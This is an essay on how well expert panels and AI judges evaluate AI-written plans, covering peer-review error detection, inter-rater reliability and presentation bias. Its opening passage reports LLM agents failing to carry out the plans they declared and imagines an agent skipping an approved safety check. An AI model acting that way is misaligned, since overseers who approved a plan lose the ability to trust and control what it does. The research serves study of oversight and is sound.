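When an AI system will also carry out the plan, there is a further gap between the plan it declares and the actions it takes. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured this gap in September with three language models. The tasks involved using websites, repairing software and acting in a simulated household. In the basic set-up, a model wrote a plan and then chose its actions one at a time with access to the plan. A rule-based checker tested whether the actions included the declared steps in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between.

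Between 12% and 68% of runs passed, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Runs with long plans passed least often. On one set of website tasks, the model Qwen3.6 followed 59% of its plans with four or five steps but only 5% of those with more than ten.

An agent is sometimes right to depart from its plan, for example when a web page turns out not to exist. But when Oota and colleagues built versions in which the software made the agent work in the way it had declared, success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the software repairs. Keeping to the plan may not explain the whole gain, because some of these versions could also revise the plan or try several and pick the best result. The three models were not among the strongest of 2026, so leading systems may follow their plans more closely.

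Suppose the hospital let an AI agent run the move to the new records system. A panel might approve the agent's plan because it includes a check of connected software, and the agent might then skip the check. Human project teams skip steps too, but a hospital can ask a project manager whether the check is done and hold her accountable for the answer.

### The anaesthetic plans

*Generation of preoperative anaesthetic plans by ChatGPT-4.0* (Abdel Malek, van Velzen and colleagues, 2025) drew a conclusion about process from finished plans. The researchers gave ChatGPT ten complicated surgical cases from a Dutch teaching hospital and asked for an anaesthetic plan for each. Eight senior anaesthetists answered the same questions. A committee of three others, each with more than 20 years' experience, wrote their own plans and then discussed ChatGPT's with the researchers, apparently knowing that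 ChatGPT had written them.

The committee found the plans fairly coherent but saw some inadequacy in all ten cases. Abdel Malek and colleagues concluded that the plans were unlikely to result from clinical reasoning. Their reason was that ChatGPT recommended general anaesthesia every time and never suggested a regional technique, such as an epidural or a nerve block, which numbs only part of the body.

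Repeating an answer is, by itself, weak evidence that a planner isn't reasoning. The eight anaesthetists chose a breathing tube in the windpipe for every patient who needed general anaesthesia, while ChatGPT's choice of device varied, but that doesn't suggest the anaesthetists weren't thinking. A repeated answer is a problem when the patient's circumstances call for a different one. In three cases (a shoulder replacement and operations to remove the oesophagus and the stomach), at least six of the eight anaesthetists added a regional technique. ChatGPT advised against a regional technique for two of those patients, although neither had a condition that ruled it out.

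In the other seven cases, most of the anaesthetists also chose general anaesthesia alone. A program that ignored the patient and always printed "general anaesthesia" would therefore have agreed with the majority in seven of the ten cases. A reader who saw only one of those seven plans could not have known whether ChatGPT's choice depended on the patient. The shoulder plan provided poor pain relief, but on its own that might have been an oversight or a preference. Readers needed all ten plans to see that ChatGPT never varied its choice.

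One plan still led the committee to think that the reasoning might be flawed. The patient needed an urgent Caesarean and had dangerously high blood pressure from pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. ChatGPT advised having the drug noradrenaline ready, although it raises blood pressure. That advice was certainly doubtful for this patient, but one doubtful step can come from a bad method or from a slip in applying a good one.

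When the researchers entered one of the cases again, ChatGPT recommended the opposite approach, which they attributed to a setting that makes its output partly random. This gets only a sentence in the paper, but it is the most telling observation about the process. The patient had not changed, so something other than the patient's needs must have decided between the two plans. However, this also weakens the argument from repetition, because a second run of all ten cases might have produced more variety. Opposite plans are also not always a sign of bad reasoning. For the Caesarean, five anaesthetists chose general anaesthesia and three chose a spinal.

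The ten plans support the fairly narrow claim that ChatGPT's choice of technique for three patients stayed the same despite facts that should have changed it. They do not show that no clinical reasoning took place, and Abdel Malek and colleagues acknowledge that they neither assessed the reasons behind ChatGPT's choices nor asked it follow-up questions. The model also dates from May 2023, so its mistakes are a poor guide to what current systems would do.

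Changing one fact at a time could make their approach much stronger. The hospital could request several plans from a brief that mentions the dialysis machines and several from an otherwise identical brief that doesn't. If the steps change in the right way on most runs, that is good evidence that the system takes account of connected equipment, however it works internally.

### What a panel can judge from finished plans

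Of the three meanings, a panel can assess the rationale most directly, because all of it is in the document. Reviewers can decide whether low weekend admissions are a good reason to switch systems on a Saturday, or whether the budget contradicts the training schedule.

Panelists can assess the justification only as far as they know the facts. Health services managers know that hospital software rarely stands alone, so they could notice that the plan does not include a check for connected software. They would not know that this hospital's pharmacy looks up allergies in the old records unless somebody told them. An accurate list of the connected software would let the panel judge the steps much better, but whoever prepared it would have done the work that the plan left out.

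A panel can't judge from one finished plan the process that produced it. It could learn something about that process from many plans written for deliberately varied cases, but panels seldom work that way. GDPval's comparisons, for example, can show which document is better for one task, but not whether a system would have changed its plan for a different hospital.

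## Whether experts notice reasoning that is missing

A reviewer who adds up the budget in the hospital's plan will notice if the total is wrong. But the reviewer will notice the missing check of connected software only if they think of it themselves, because the plan doesn't mention it.

Some omissions stand out anyway. Anyone who has read a few project plans will notice one without a budget, and an experienced health services manager may look for connected software. She is less likely to think of the dialysis machines, because few hospitals connect them to patient records. Premise 2 requires experts to notice unusual omissions as well as familiar ones.

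### The car that wouldn't start

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment on how people respond to an incomplete list of causes. They used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. The failure was a car that wouldn't start (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, *Facts vs. Fears*, 1980). The full tree had six main branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief, plus a seventh labelled "All Other Problems".

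College students estimated how many of every 100 times a car failed to start belonged to each branch of the tree. Ninety-three saw the full tree, 29 saw one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The instructions warned that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", so a student who noticed that the battery was missing could count flat batteries under "all other problems".

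Most of the missing causes simply disappeared from the estimates. The researchers then repeated the study with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, and the same thing happened to a lesser extent:

| Who judged, and which branches were missing | Share given to "all other problems" | Share needed to cover what was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
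| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column is the sum of what people who saw the full tree assigned to the missing branches and to "all other problems". Because it comes from their answers rather than from breakdown statistics, the experiment tests whether people allow for what is missing, not whether they know why cars fail.

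The mechanics accounted for more of the missing branches than the students did, so Slovic and colleagues seem a little harsh in describing them as almost as insensitive to the omission as ordinary people. Students who saw the full tree gave 7.8% to "all other problems". Those who saw the shortened tree, which left out the ignition, should have given that category 39 points more but added only 6.2, or 16% of what was missing. The mechanics added 15.5 of 38.1 points, or 41%, so they still missed more than half, even though they repaired ignition systems for a living. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the shortened one, so the size of their advantage over the students is uncertain.

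In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the overall chance of a car failing to start was lower. If readers of plans react the same way, a short table of risks could make a project look safer than a long one would, and the panel would reward an author for leaving risks out.

In 1988 Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo reported the same bias among experienced managers in the hospitality industry. Ofir (2000), in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't adjust fully. This fits the mechanics' results. Expertise helps people notice omissions, but not enough to assume that they will.

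Ofir also found that people who had to think of more causes gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who had to think of fewer. The longer list was harder to produce, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few causes were left. This affected people who knew less about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the causes they remembered. So if the hospital asks its panel to name ten things the plan leaves out, the members who know least about hospital software may run out of ideas and conclude that the plan is complete.

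The mechanics' results may not apply to reviewers of plans, because a fault tree differs from a plan and nobody asked the mechanics what was missing. They were dividing 100 failures among the headings they were given, and some may have counted an ignition fault under the battery. Reviewers who are looking for gaps might do better, but the tree had a labelled space for anything it left out, and few plans have one.

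### Nine major errors in a medical paper

In the best-known trial of this kind, the participants were reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal, and they were looking for faults. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, took three published reports of randomised trials about organising clinical work, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and put nine major and five minor errors into each report. Two researchers then counted the errors each reviewer mentioned.

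Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed results for 607 reviewers in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. Before any training, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or 29%. They found an average of 2.71 in the second paper and 3.0 in the third.

Reviewers varied a great deal in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each error, the standard deviation would have been about 1.4. Some reviewers must have been consistently more skilled or more thorough than others, so a panel's results depend partly on who is on it.

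After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a control group received nothing. On the second paper, two or three months later, the home-study group found an average of 3.14 of the nine major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the control group 2.13, so training helped reviewers find about one more error. By the third paper, about six months later, the trained groups' lead had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for earlier performance.

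These later averages also slightly overstate how many errors reviewers find, because the reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors on it (2.11 on average) than those who continued (2.67).

Many reviewers still reached the right verdict. On the first paper, 70% of those who later continued and 58% of those who dropped out recommended rejection. But the paper had nine major errors, so each reviewer had nine chances to find a reason to reject it. A reviewer with an independent 29% chance of noticing each error has a 95% chance of noticing at least one. The hospital's plan may have only one serious gap, which the same reviewer would have a 29% chance of noticing.

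Reviewers were best at spotting biased randomisation, the assignment of patients to treatments in a way that could favour one treatment. This is a textbook fault, so they knew to look for it. The 2008 analysis warned editors that reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about a study's context. A panel could miss such errors in the hospital's plan too, and whether that plan is safe depends on what the old records system is connected to.

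The 29% is an average over all the major errors, so it doesn't measure how often reviewers notice omissions. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study that comes closer to measuring this, in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. A reporting deficiency is usually information that a paper should have included but didn't. The deficiencies in this study were already in the papers, rather than planted by researchers. But authors sometimes do a check and forget to report it, so a reporting deficiency doesn't always mean that the work itself was deficient.

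### Lack of effort or lack of insight

The BMJ's reviewers were unpaid and had other jobs. They may have been able to find many more errors than they wrote down.

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at the University of Oxford, made this objection in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. She had unknowingly reviewed a test paper with eight planted errors, apparently in an earlier BMJ experiment. She told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to take a closer look if they wanted more, but they never asked. On a count of errors she would have scored at most three out of eight, even though she had told the journal everything it needed to make a decision.

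Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers in their own trial may have stopped looking for errors once they found a fatal flaw, as Greenhalgh suggests. But this can't explain the results of the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection. According to the 2008 analysis, they found fewer errors than those who did. Fewer than 40% of them reported the biased randomisation, compared with over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection. The reviewers who didn't recommend rejection matter most for certification because they let a bad paper through.

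Some reviewers may have read the paper carelessly or in a hurry. Schroter and colleagues asked for each review within three weeks, but differences in the time spent reviewing don't seem to explain how many errors people found. On the second paper, the trained groups found more errors than the control group without taking significantly longer. All three groups spent less time on the third paper than on the earlier ones, yet they found no fewer errors on average, although the third paper's errors may have been easier to spot.

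The trial can't show whether payment would have helped, because no reviewer was paid. The reviewers also knew that the papers were part of a study, which may have made some careless and others more careful. A few discovered that the papers came from published articles. Some of these reviewers assumed that the work must be good, while others realised that somebody had tampered with it and looked harder.

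Other research also suggests that training reviewers helps little. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the randomised trials available by 2015 and found that training did not improve the quality of reviewers' reports. A later review of ten studies by Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

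Bruce and colleagues report that adding a statistician to the reviewers did improve the final papers, by a moderate 0.58 standard deviations, but this estimate came from only two trials. It suggests that the hospital might gain more by adding an engineer who knows how medical software connects than by giving its managers a day's training.

### Planted errors in 2026

In 2026 researchers tested both human and AI reviewers in this way. For *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) paid 12 people with teaching experience to judge 12 teaching videos. The experts first scored each video on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and explanations, and rated how far they agreed with each one.

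The researchers had changed some of the AI system's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the experts that the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 altered scores and 10% of the correct ones. They disagreed with 29% of the scores that were off by two points and 55% of those that were off by four.

These experts were paid, had a specific claim to check and had already judged the same video. Dong and colleagues had also excluded errors that nobody could verify from the video. The experts still missed more than half of the planted errors. However, those errors were wrong scores, not gaps in plans, and some were matters of degree on which experienced teachers can disagree.

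Researchers can test far more errors with AI reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. AI models found nearly all of the errors in the first set, so Litvak made the test harder, partly by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. The need for deletions to make the test harder is some evidence that they are harder to notice than mistakes.

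On the harder set, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught the most errors, 71, and a commercial tool called Reviewer3 caught the fewest, 30. Together, the 11 systems caught 93. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about registering the study in advance and about reporting every measure. Without those statements, readers can't rule out that the researchers measured many things and reported only the ones that gave the result they wanted, but none of the systems flagged this.

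Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked, but no human experts took the test. He doesn't say how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so the results don't give a detection rate for omissions. An AI judge decided which errors the systems had caught, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions. He also didn't measure false alarms, which may have been common, since one version of GPT-5.5 wrote 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 planted errors. The systems date from March to June 2026, and newer models may well catch some of the seven.

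AbsenceBench, a 2025 test that Litvak compares with his own, gave AI models a document and a copy with parts removed, and asked them what was missing. The models did badly even though they had both versions. A panel reviewing a plan has no complete version to compare it with, although a human expert may have a good idea of what one should look like.

Reviewers may also need outside information to detect a fault that is on the page. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found about 80% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers but only 18% of the errors in those papers' descriptions of other work. A reviewer can sometimes catch a wrong number because it contradicts another number in the same paper, but has to read the other study to catch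 a false description of it.

The researchers' own system, Skepthical, fetches and reads the cited papers, and it found 47% of those citation errors. On the machine-learning papers, where the models seemed to have learned the literature already, GPT-5.5 did about as well without fetching anything. This suggests that reviewers need to either know the relevant facts already or look them up.

None of these experiments tests premise 2 directly. To do that, researchers would have to take a set of AI-written plans, remove a necessary piece of reasoning from some of them, and show the whole set to blinded experts. The existing experiments were about cars, medical and scientific papers, and teaching videos. Their results make it unsafe to assume that experts would notice a gap in a plan, but we can't estimate from them how often experts would miss one.

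### Five reviewers and one gap

A panel has several members, and it only takes one to point out a gap. Suppose that five reviewers read the hospital's plan, and each has the BMJ reviewers' 29% chance of noticing the missing check. If they notice or miss it independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is:

1 − (1 − 0.287)⁵ ≈ 0.82

The chance that a majority notice, meaning at least three of the five, is much lower:

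10 × 0.287³ × 0.713² + 5 × 0.287⁴ × 0.713 + 0.287⁵ ≈ 0.15

So the panel finds the gap 82% of the time if the hospital acts on any member's concern, but only 15% of the time if it waits for a majority, which is worse than a single reviewer would do. Majority voting improves accuracy when each voter is right more than half the time, but it makes the panel more likely to miss a gap that each reviewer would probably miss alone.

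The way many evaluations combine their judges' answers has a similar effect. GDPval used three graders for each output. If each had a 29% chance of noticing a gap, at least one would notice it 64% of the time, but two or more would notice it only 20% of the time. A grader who noticed the gap could be outvoted by two colleagues who preferred the document for its clear timetable.

The 82% is too high, because reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same things. Suppose 70% of reviewers would find each of three errors in a paper, and only 8% would find each of the other six. The average reviewer still finds 2.58 of the nine, as in the BMJ trial. A panel of five would almost always find each easy error but would have only a 34% chance of finding each hard one. On average, the panel would find 56% of the nine errors instead of 82%.

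Under the majority rule, the average chance of finding an error would rise from 15% to 28%, but only because most of the panel would notice the easy errors. A majority would find a given hard error in about one of every 200 panels. Even if the hospital acted on every comment, it would need 36 reviewers for a 95% chance of finding a given hard error.

Litvak's results show how large this effect can be. If the 11 systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. Between them, they would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors, but seven were missed by every system. This is partly because some of the systems were versions of the same model. Running the same model three times didn't find more errors, but adding different models did.

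All 12 EduPanel experts also missed a mistake in a video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The video said that DNA is copied in a stage called prophase I, but the copying happens earlier. The experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge. The AI system flagged the mistake. The experts were qualified to judge teaching, but another dozen with the same background might have missed it as well.

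Engineers call something similar a common-mode failure, in which a single cause disables several safeguards that are supposed to be independent. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. Their control cables ran too close together, and one fire damaged all five systems. Five health services managers who learned from the same kind of project may not be independent either.

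Acting on any reviewer's concern also produces more false alarms. The table applies both rules to the EduPanel figures, again assuming that the reviewers judge independently:

| | Planted errors caught | Correct scores wrongly challenged |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 44% | 10% |
| At least one of five | 94% | 41% |
| At least three of five | 39% | 1% |

With five experts, the hospital would face objections to about two in five of the things that were fine. That could be intolerable for an overall verdict on a plan, since almost every plan would fail. But a reviewer who reports a gap usually raises a question that somebody can answer. If one member asks whether the pharmacy uses the old records, the hospital can telephone the pharmacy, so a false alarm takes a few minutes to resolve.

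The panel therefore shouldn't vote on whether a gap matters before anyone has checked. Its members should write down their concerns separately, since someone who hears four colleagues praise the plan may decide not to mention the pharmacy. The hospital should also choose people who are likely to miss different things. A sixth health services manager probably won't think of the dialysis machines if the first five didn't, but the technician who maintains them might.

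## How far experts agree, and what agreement leaves open

The hospital's five reviewers may all approve its plan because it is sound, because they all forgot the pharmacy, or because they all liked its clear timetable. Their agreement is evidence of reliability, which is how far judges agree with one another or with their own earlier judgments. The hospital needs validity, which is how well the verdict tracks the soundness of the plan.

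Reviewers who disagree about which plans are better can't all be judging soundness accurately, so poor reliability limits validity. But reviewers can also agree because they share a mistake, so good reliability doesn't guarantee validity.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. It can make judges look more reliable than they are, because judges who paid no attention would still agree some of the time. If two judges each pass 90% of plans at random, they will both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so they will agree on 82%.

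A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement beyond chance with the most there could have been:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. In this table, two pairs of reviewers each judge 100 plans:

| | Both pass | Reviewers differ | Both fail | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
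|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer passes 50 | 44 | 12 | 44 | 88% | 50% | 0.76 |
| Each reviewer passes 90 | 84 | 12 | 4 | 88% | 82% | 0.33 |

Both pairs of reviewers agree on 88 of the 100 plans. But in the pair where each reviewer passes 90, 16 plans get a fail from at least one reviewer, and only four of those get a fail from both. Those 16 plans matter most to a hospital that wants to catch bad plans.

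Kappa can't be calculated when evaluators put every item in the same category. *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery* reports that this happened when evaluators judged whether each of 120 AI answers had recognised the patient's problem. Observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance were both 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero. Similarly, if every plan a panel sees is good enough to pass, perfect agreement doesn't show that its members would recognise a bad one.

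For scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the plans. Suppose one reviewer gives three plans 4, 5 and 6, and another gives them 6, 7 and 8. They rank the plans identically and always differ by 2 points, so an ordinary correlation would be 1. But the variance between the plans' average scores is 1 and the variance between the reviewers' averages is 2, so the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement is 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33. The 2-point gap matters if the hospital has a pass mark of 6, because the first reviewer would pass only one plan and the second would pass all three.

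### GDPval's 71%

GDPval's human graders agreed 71% of the time, but that figure counts partial agreements. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores, so a pair counted as half an agreement when one grader called a tie and the other had a preference. If one pair in five were like that, only 61% of pairs would have matched exactly.

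The paper doesn't report kappa, which it calls "less directly applicable" to ordered scores like these. We can estimate it by making an assumption about how often each outcome occurred. If there were no ties, and graders preferred the model's work half the time, chance agreement would be 50%:

kappa = (0.708 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.42

Graders would have the same agreement rate if they always agreed on about 42% of the comparisons and tossed coins for the rest. If wins, losses and ties were equally common, chance agreement on the paper's measure would be 56% and kappa would be about 0.34.

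Correcting for chance agreement also makes GDPval's automated grader look less impressive. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, which Patwardhan and colleagues describe as within 5% of the agreement between humans. If there were no ties and verdicts were evenly split, its kappa would be 0.31, about three-quarters of the kappa between humans.

The 71% agreement rate shouldn't be carried over to newer models, and agreement should be measured again for each new win rate. GPT-5.5's reported win rate is 84.9% if we count ties as wins. Two graders who each chose its work at random that often would agree 74% of the time, so 71% agreement would be worse than chance.

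### How much scientific reviewers agree

Journal peer review provides a benchmark for expert agreement. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation was 0.34, so only about a third of the variation in reviewers' scores came from differences between manuscripts. The average kappa was 0.17. At that level, if each reviewer recommended half of the manuscripts, two reviewers would agree about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

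GDPval's estimated 0.42 looks good beside that, though choosing the better of two documents may be easier than deciding whether one deserves publication.

The true figures for peer review may be even lower. Larger studies found less agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues suspect that journals publish small studies mainly when they report high agreement. The estimated intraclass correlation is 0.23 when large studies are given more weight.

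They also found no sign that reviewers agree more when authors' names are hidden from them, and ruled out such an effect. That conclusion is too strong, because only three of the 44 results in this analysis came from journals known to hide names. Still, there is little reason to expect blinding to fix a panel's disagreements.

Grant applications are closer to plans, since they describe work not yet done. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The average intraclass correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, below the 0.75 that researchers commonly call good. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members did, although the researchers had expected them to agree more.

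### What more reviewers can fix

A hospital can make its panel's score more reliable by averaging more reviewers. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* reviewers when a single reviewer's reliability is *r*:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With five reviewers like those in the journal studies, the result is:

5 × 0.34 / (1 + 4 × 0.34) ≈ 0.72

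The formula works because differences between plans affect every reviewer's score, while individual reviewers' errors tend to cancel out when scores are averaged. With one reviewer, the plans account for 0.34 of the variance and everything else for 0.66. Averaging five independent reviewers' scores leaves the 0.34 unchanged and divides the 0.66 by five, giving 0.132. The plans' share of the variance in the average score is then 0.34/(0.34 + 0.132), which is again 0.72.

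Reaching 0.75 takes six such reviewers, and reaching 0.90 takes 18. Few evaluations of AI use nearly that many. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 health-care studies in which people rated AI answers, and found that panels generally had five members or fewer. Like majority voting, averaging can also hide the score of the one reviewer who noticed a gap.

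Another approach is to have the same few people read everything. Bornmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small number of paid experts each reviewed all the grant proposals in their field. With an average of 4.3 experts per proposal, their ratings of the researchers reached a reliability of 0.88. But these experts could see the researchers' track records, and a blinded panel has no track record to rate.

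Reliability limits validity, or how closely scores can track a plan's soundness. A score can be modeled as a stable part, reflecting what other reviewers would also see in the plan, plus noise unrelated to soundness. If the stable part tracked soundness perfectly, the score's correlation with soundness would equal its correlation with its own stable part, which is the square root of the reliability. The maximum is therefore √0.34, or 0.58, for one reviewer and √0.72, or 0.85, for the average of five.

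These are the best possible values. A panel reaches them only if everything its members agree about is soundness.

### Low agreement about AI systems' work

Some recent evaluations of AI also have reliability problems. For *Comparative Outcomes of ChatGPT Versus Faculty-Facilitated Simulation Design by Medical Students* (Taniguchi, Myers and colleagues, 2026), three physicians rated ten plans for training exercises in which students treat a manikin. Student groups wrote five of the plans over several months with faculty guidance. Three other students wrote the other five with ChatGPT, in an average of 37 minutes each. The physicians didn't know which plans were written with ChatGPT.

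Taniguchi and colleagues found that the ChatGPT-assisted plans scored higher for materials and resources, and they found no other differences. They concluded that the two sets were comparable in quality, although the raters' agreement was low in most categories.

Low agreement weakens that conclusion because noisy scores can hide real differences. If these raters were as reliable as journal reviewers, the average of three raters' scores would have a reliability of 0.61. A true difference of one standard deviation between the two sets would then appear as about 0.78 standard deviations in the scores, and a comparison of five pairs would probably miss it. The students used ChatGPT 3.5, now long outdated, but a newer model would not make the raters agree more.

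Disagreement can also be milder than it first appears. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) had 15 clinicians rate 250 pieces of health content, most of them AI-generated, on ten qualities such as accuracy and completeness. Two clinicians gave the same response only 31% to 53% of the time, depending on the task. Merging "agree" with "strongly agree", and "disagree" with "strongly disagree", raised the range to 59% to 80%. Many clinicians had therefore shared an opinion but differed in how strongly they held it, although fewer categories also make chance agreement more likely.

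The clinicians were instructed to imagine an expert's answer before scoring anything. This is a sensible way to look for omissions, but eight of the 15 said they were only "somewhat confident" in doing it. Two clinicians who imagine different answers will also find different things missing.

Even when judges disagree about individual documents, their averages can be informative. In *Can GPT-3.5 generate and code discharge summaries?*, clinicians rated the acceptability of discharge summaries from real hospitals and from GPT-3.5. For both kinds, they agreed with each other about as much as they would have by chance (kappa of −0.06 and 0.04). Yet the real summaries averaged 4.55 and the AI's averaged 2.2. As a group, the clinicians could clearly tell good summaries from bad, but a hospital would have learned little from one clinician's view of which real summary was better.

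Agreement can be very high when the criteria are narrow. In the study of third molar surgery, the evaluators agreed completely (kappa = 1) on whether each answer omitted anything critical to safety. Experts who know what to look for can agree on whether it is missing, but their agreement doesn't cover anything left out of the criteria, such as the dialysis machines.

### Judges who share a cue

Suppose the hospital's reviewers all give higher scores to plans with a tidy layout. Because they all see the same layout for each plan, this shared preference raises the panel's reliability, just as a shared ability to spot gaps would. Adding reviewers averages out their individual errors but not the preference they share.

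The table assumes that reviewers are as reliable as those in the journal studies, that half of what they agree about is layout and the other half soundness, and that layout and soundness are unrelated:

| Reviewers averaged | Reliability | Highest possible validity | Validity if half the agreement is about layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

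If half of what a panel measured was layout, its validity would never exceed 0.71, however many reviewers were added. Its reliability would still approach 1, so a report on the panel could show excellent agreement.

Reviewers have good reason to notice length, layout and a confident tone in a person's work. A consultant who hands in 30 well-organised pages has probably spent time on the problem, and if she sounds sure of herself, she is risking her reputation. These signs are useful because they take more effort than a careless person would think worthwhile. An AI system can produce 30 equally organised and confident pages in minutes, whether or not it has considered practical details such as which software reads the old records. Training models on people's approval may even strengthen these cues.

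GDPval shows that a model can produce the best-looking work without being the most accurate. Claude Opus 4.1, the overall winner in 2025, did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did so on following instructions and calculating correctly. Patwardhan and colleagues then gave GPT-5 a long set of extra instructions, mostly about checking how its files looked. The stray black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

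Some of that gain may reflect better content, because the instructions also required GPT-5 to check that its work was correct. A client can reasonably prefer a PDF without black squares, but cleaner files don't make a plan's reasoning sounder.

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) published results for GPT-6 Astra on AA-Briefcase, a test built around projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. The test rates analytical quality and presentation separately. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on analysis but worse on presentation, where Sol still led every model. A panel's overall preference for one model's work would not have revealed this trade-off.

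A confident tone is also a poor guide to whether an answer is right. On another of the firm's tests, Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 51%, well below Sol's 92%. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know.

### The Rwandan evaluation

Two studies from Rwanda measured how much one of these cues, length, affects human experts. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), community health workers recorded clinical questions like those they face at work. Five AI models and local clinicians answered them. Six other Rwandan doctors then scored, from 1 to 5, the answers to 524 questions on 11 criteria, including accuracy, omissions and understanding of local conditions.

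All five models beat the local clinicians on every criterion. Rutunda and colleagues say the doctors appeared to favour the models' structured and comprehensive answers over the clinicians' shorter ones. That could be a bias, but short answers can also leave out important material. The general practitioners' answers averaged 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant material and only 3.38 for including everything important.

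*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) estimated that when an answer was one standard deviation longer, the odds of a higher score from the same doctors rose by 20%, compared with 157% for the AI judge Claude Opus 4.1 and 238% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Length therefore swayed the human experts only slightly, which is some reassurance about relying on panels. But these were answers to single questions, and length may have more influence on a reviewer who has a long plan to read and little time.

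The main purpose of the second study was to find out whether AI judges could replace the doctors. Williams and colleagues gave five AI models the same scoring instructions and measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones:

| Who was compared | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| An AI judge with itself on a repeat run | 0.90 |
| AI judges with one another | 0.53 |
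| Doctors with one another | 0.32 |
| AI judges with doctors | 0.22 |

The AI judges scored very consistently, but their scores often differed from the doctors'. A judge counted as matching the doctors on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs (the equivalence margin). Claude, the best single judge, matched them on four of the 11 criteria. Gemini was too lenient on eight, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight. A weighted combination of three judges matched the doctors on five.

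No AI judge or combination of AI judges matched the doctors on the potential for demographic bias. The AI judges gave nearly all of the roughly 3,000 answers a perfect score, while the doctors saw bias in some of them. Anyone who looked only at how well the AI judges agreed with each other on this criterion would have thought the question was settled.

The doctors' scores are an imperfect standard, however. Two doctors scored each answer separately, then met to discuss any difference of more than one point, so their kappa of 0.32 doesn't measure independent agreement. The kappa is low even after those discussions, probably in part because most answers scored well and the scores varied little. On a measure that compares all the judges in a group at once, the doctors agreed with each other slightly more than the AI judges did (0.55 against 0.50).

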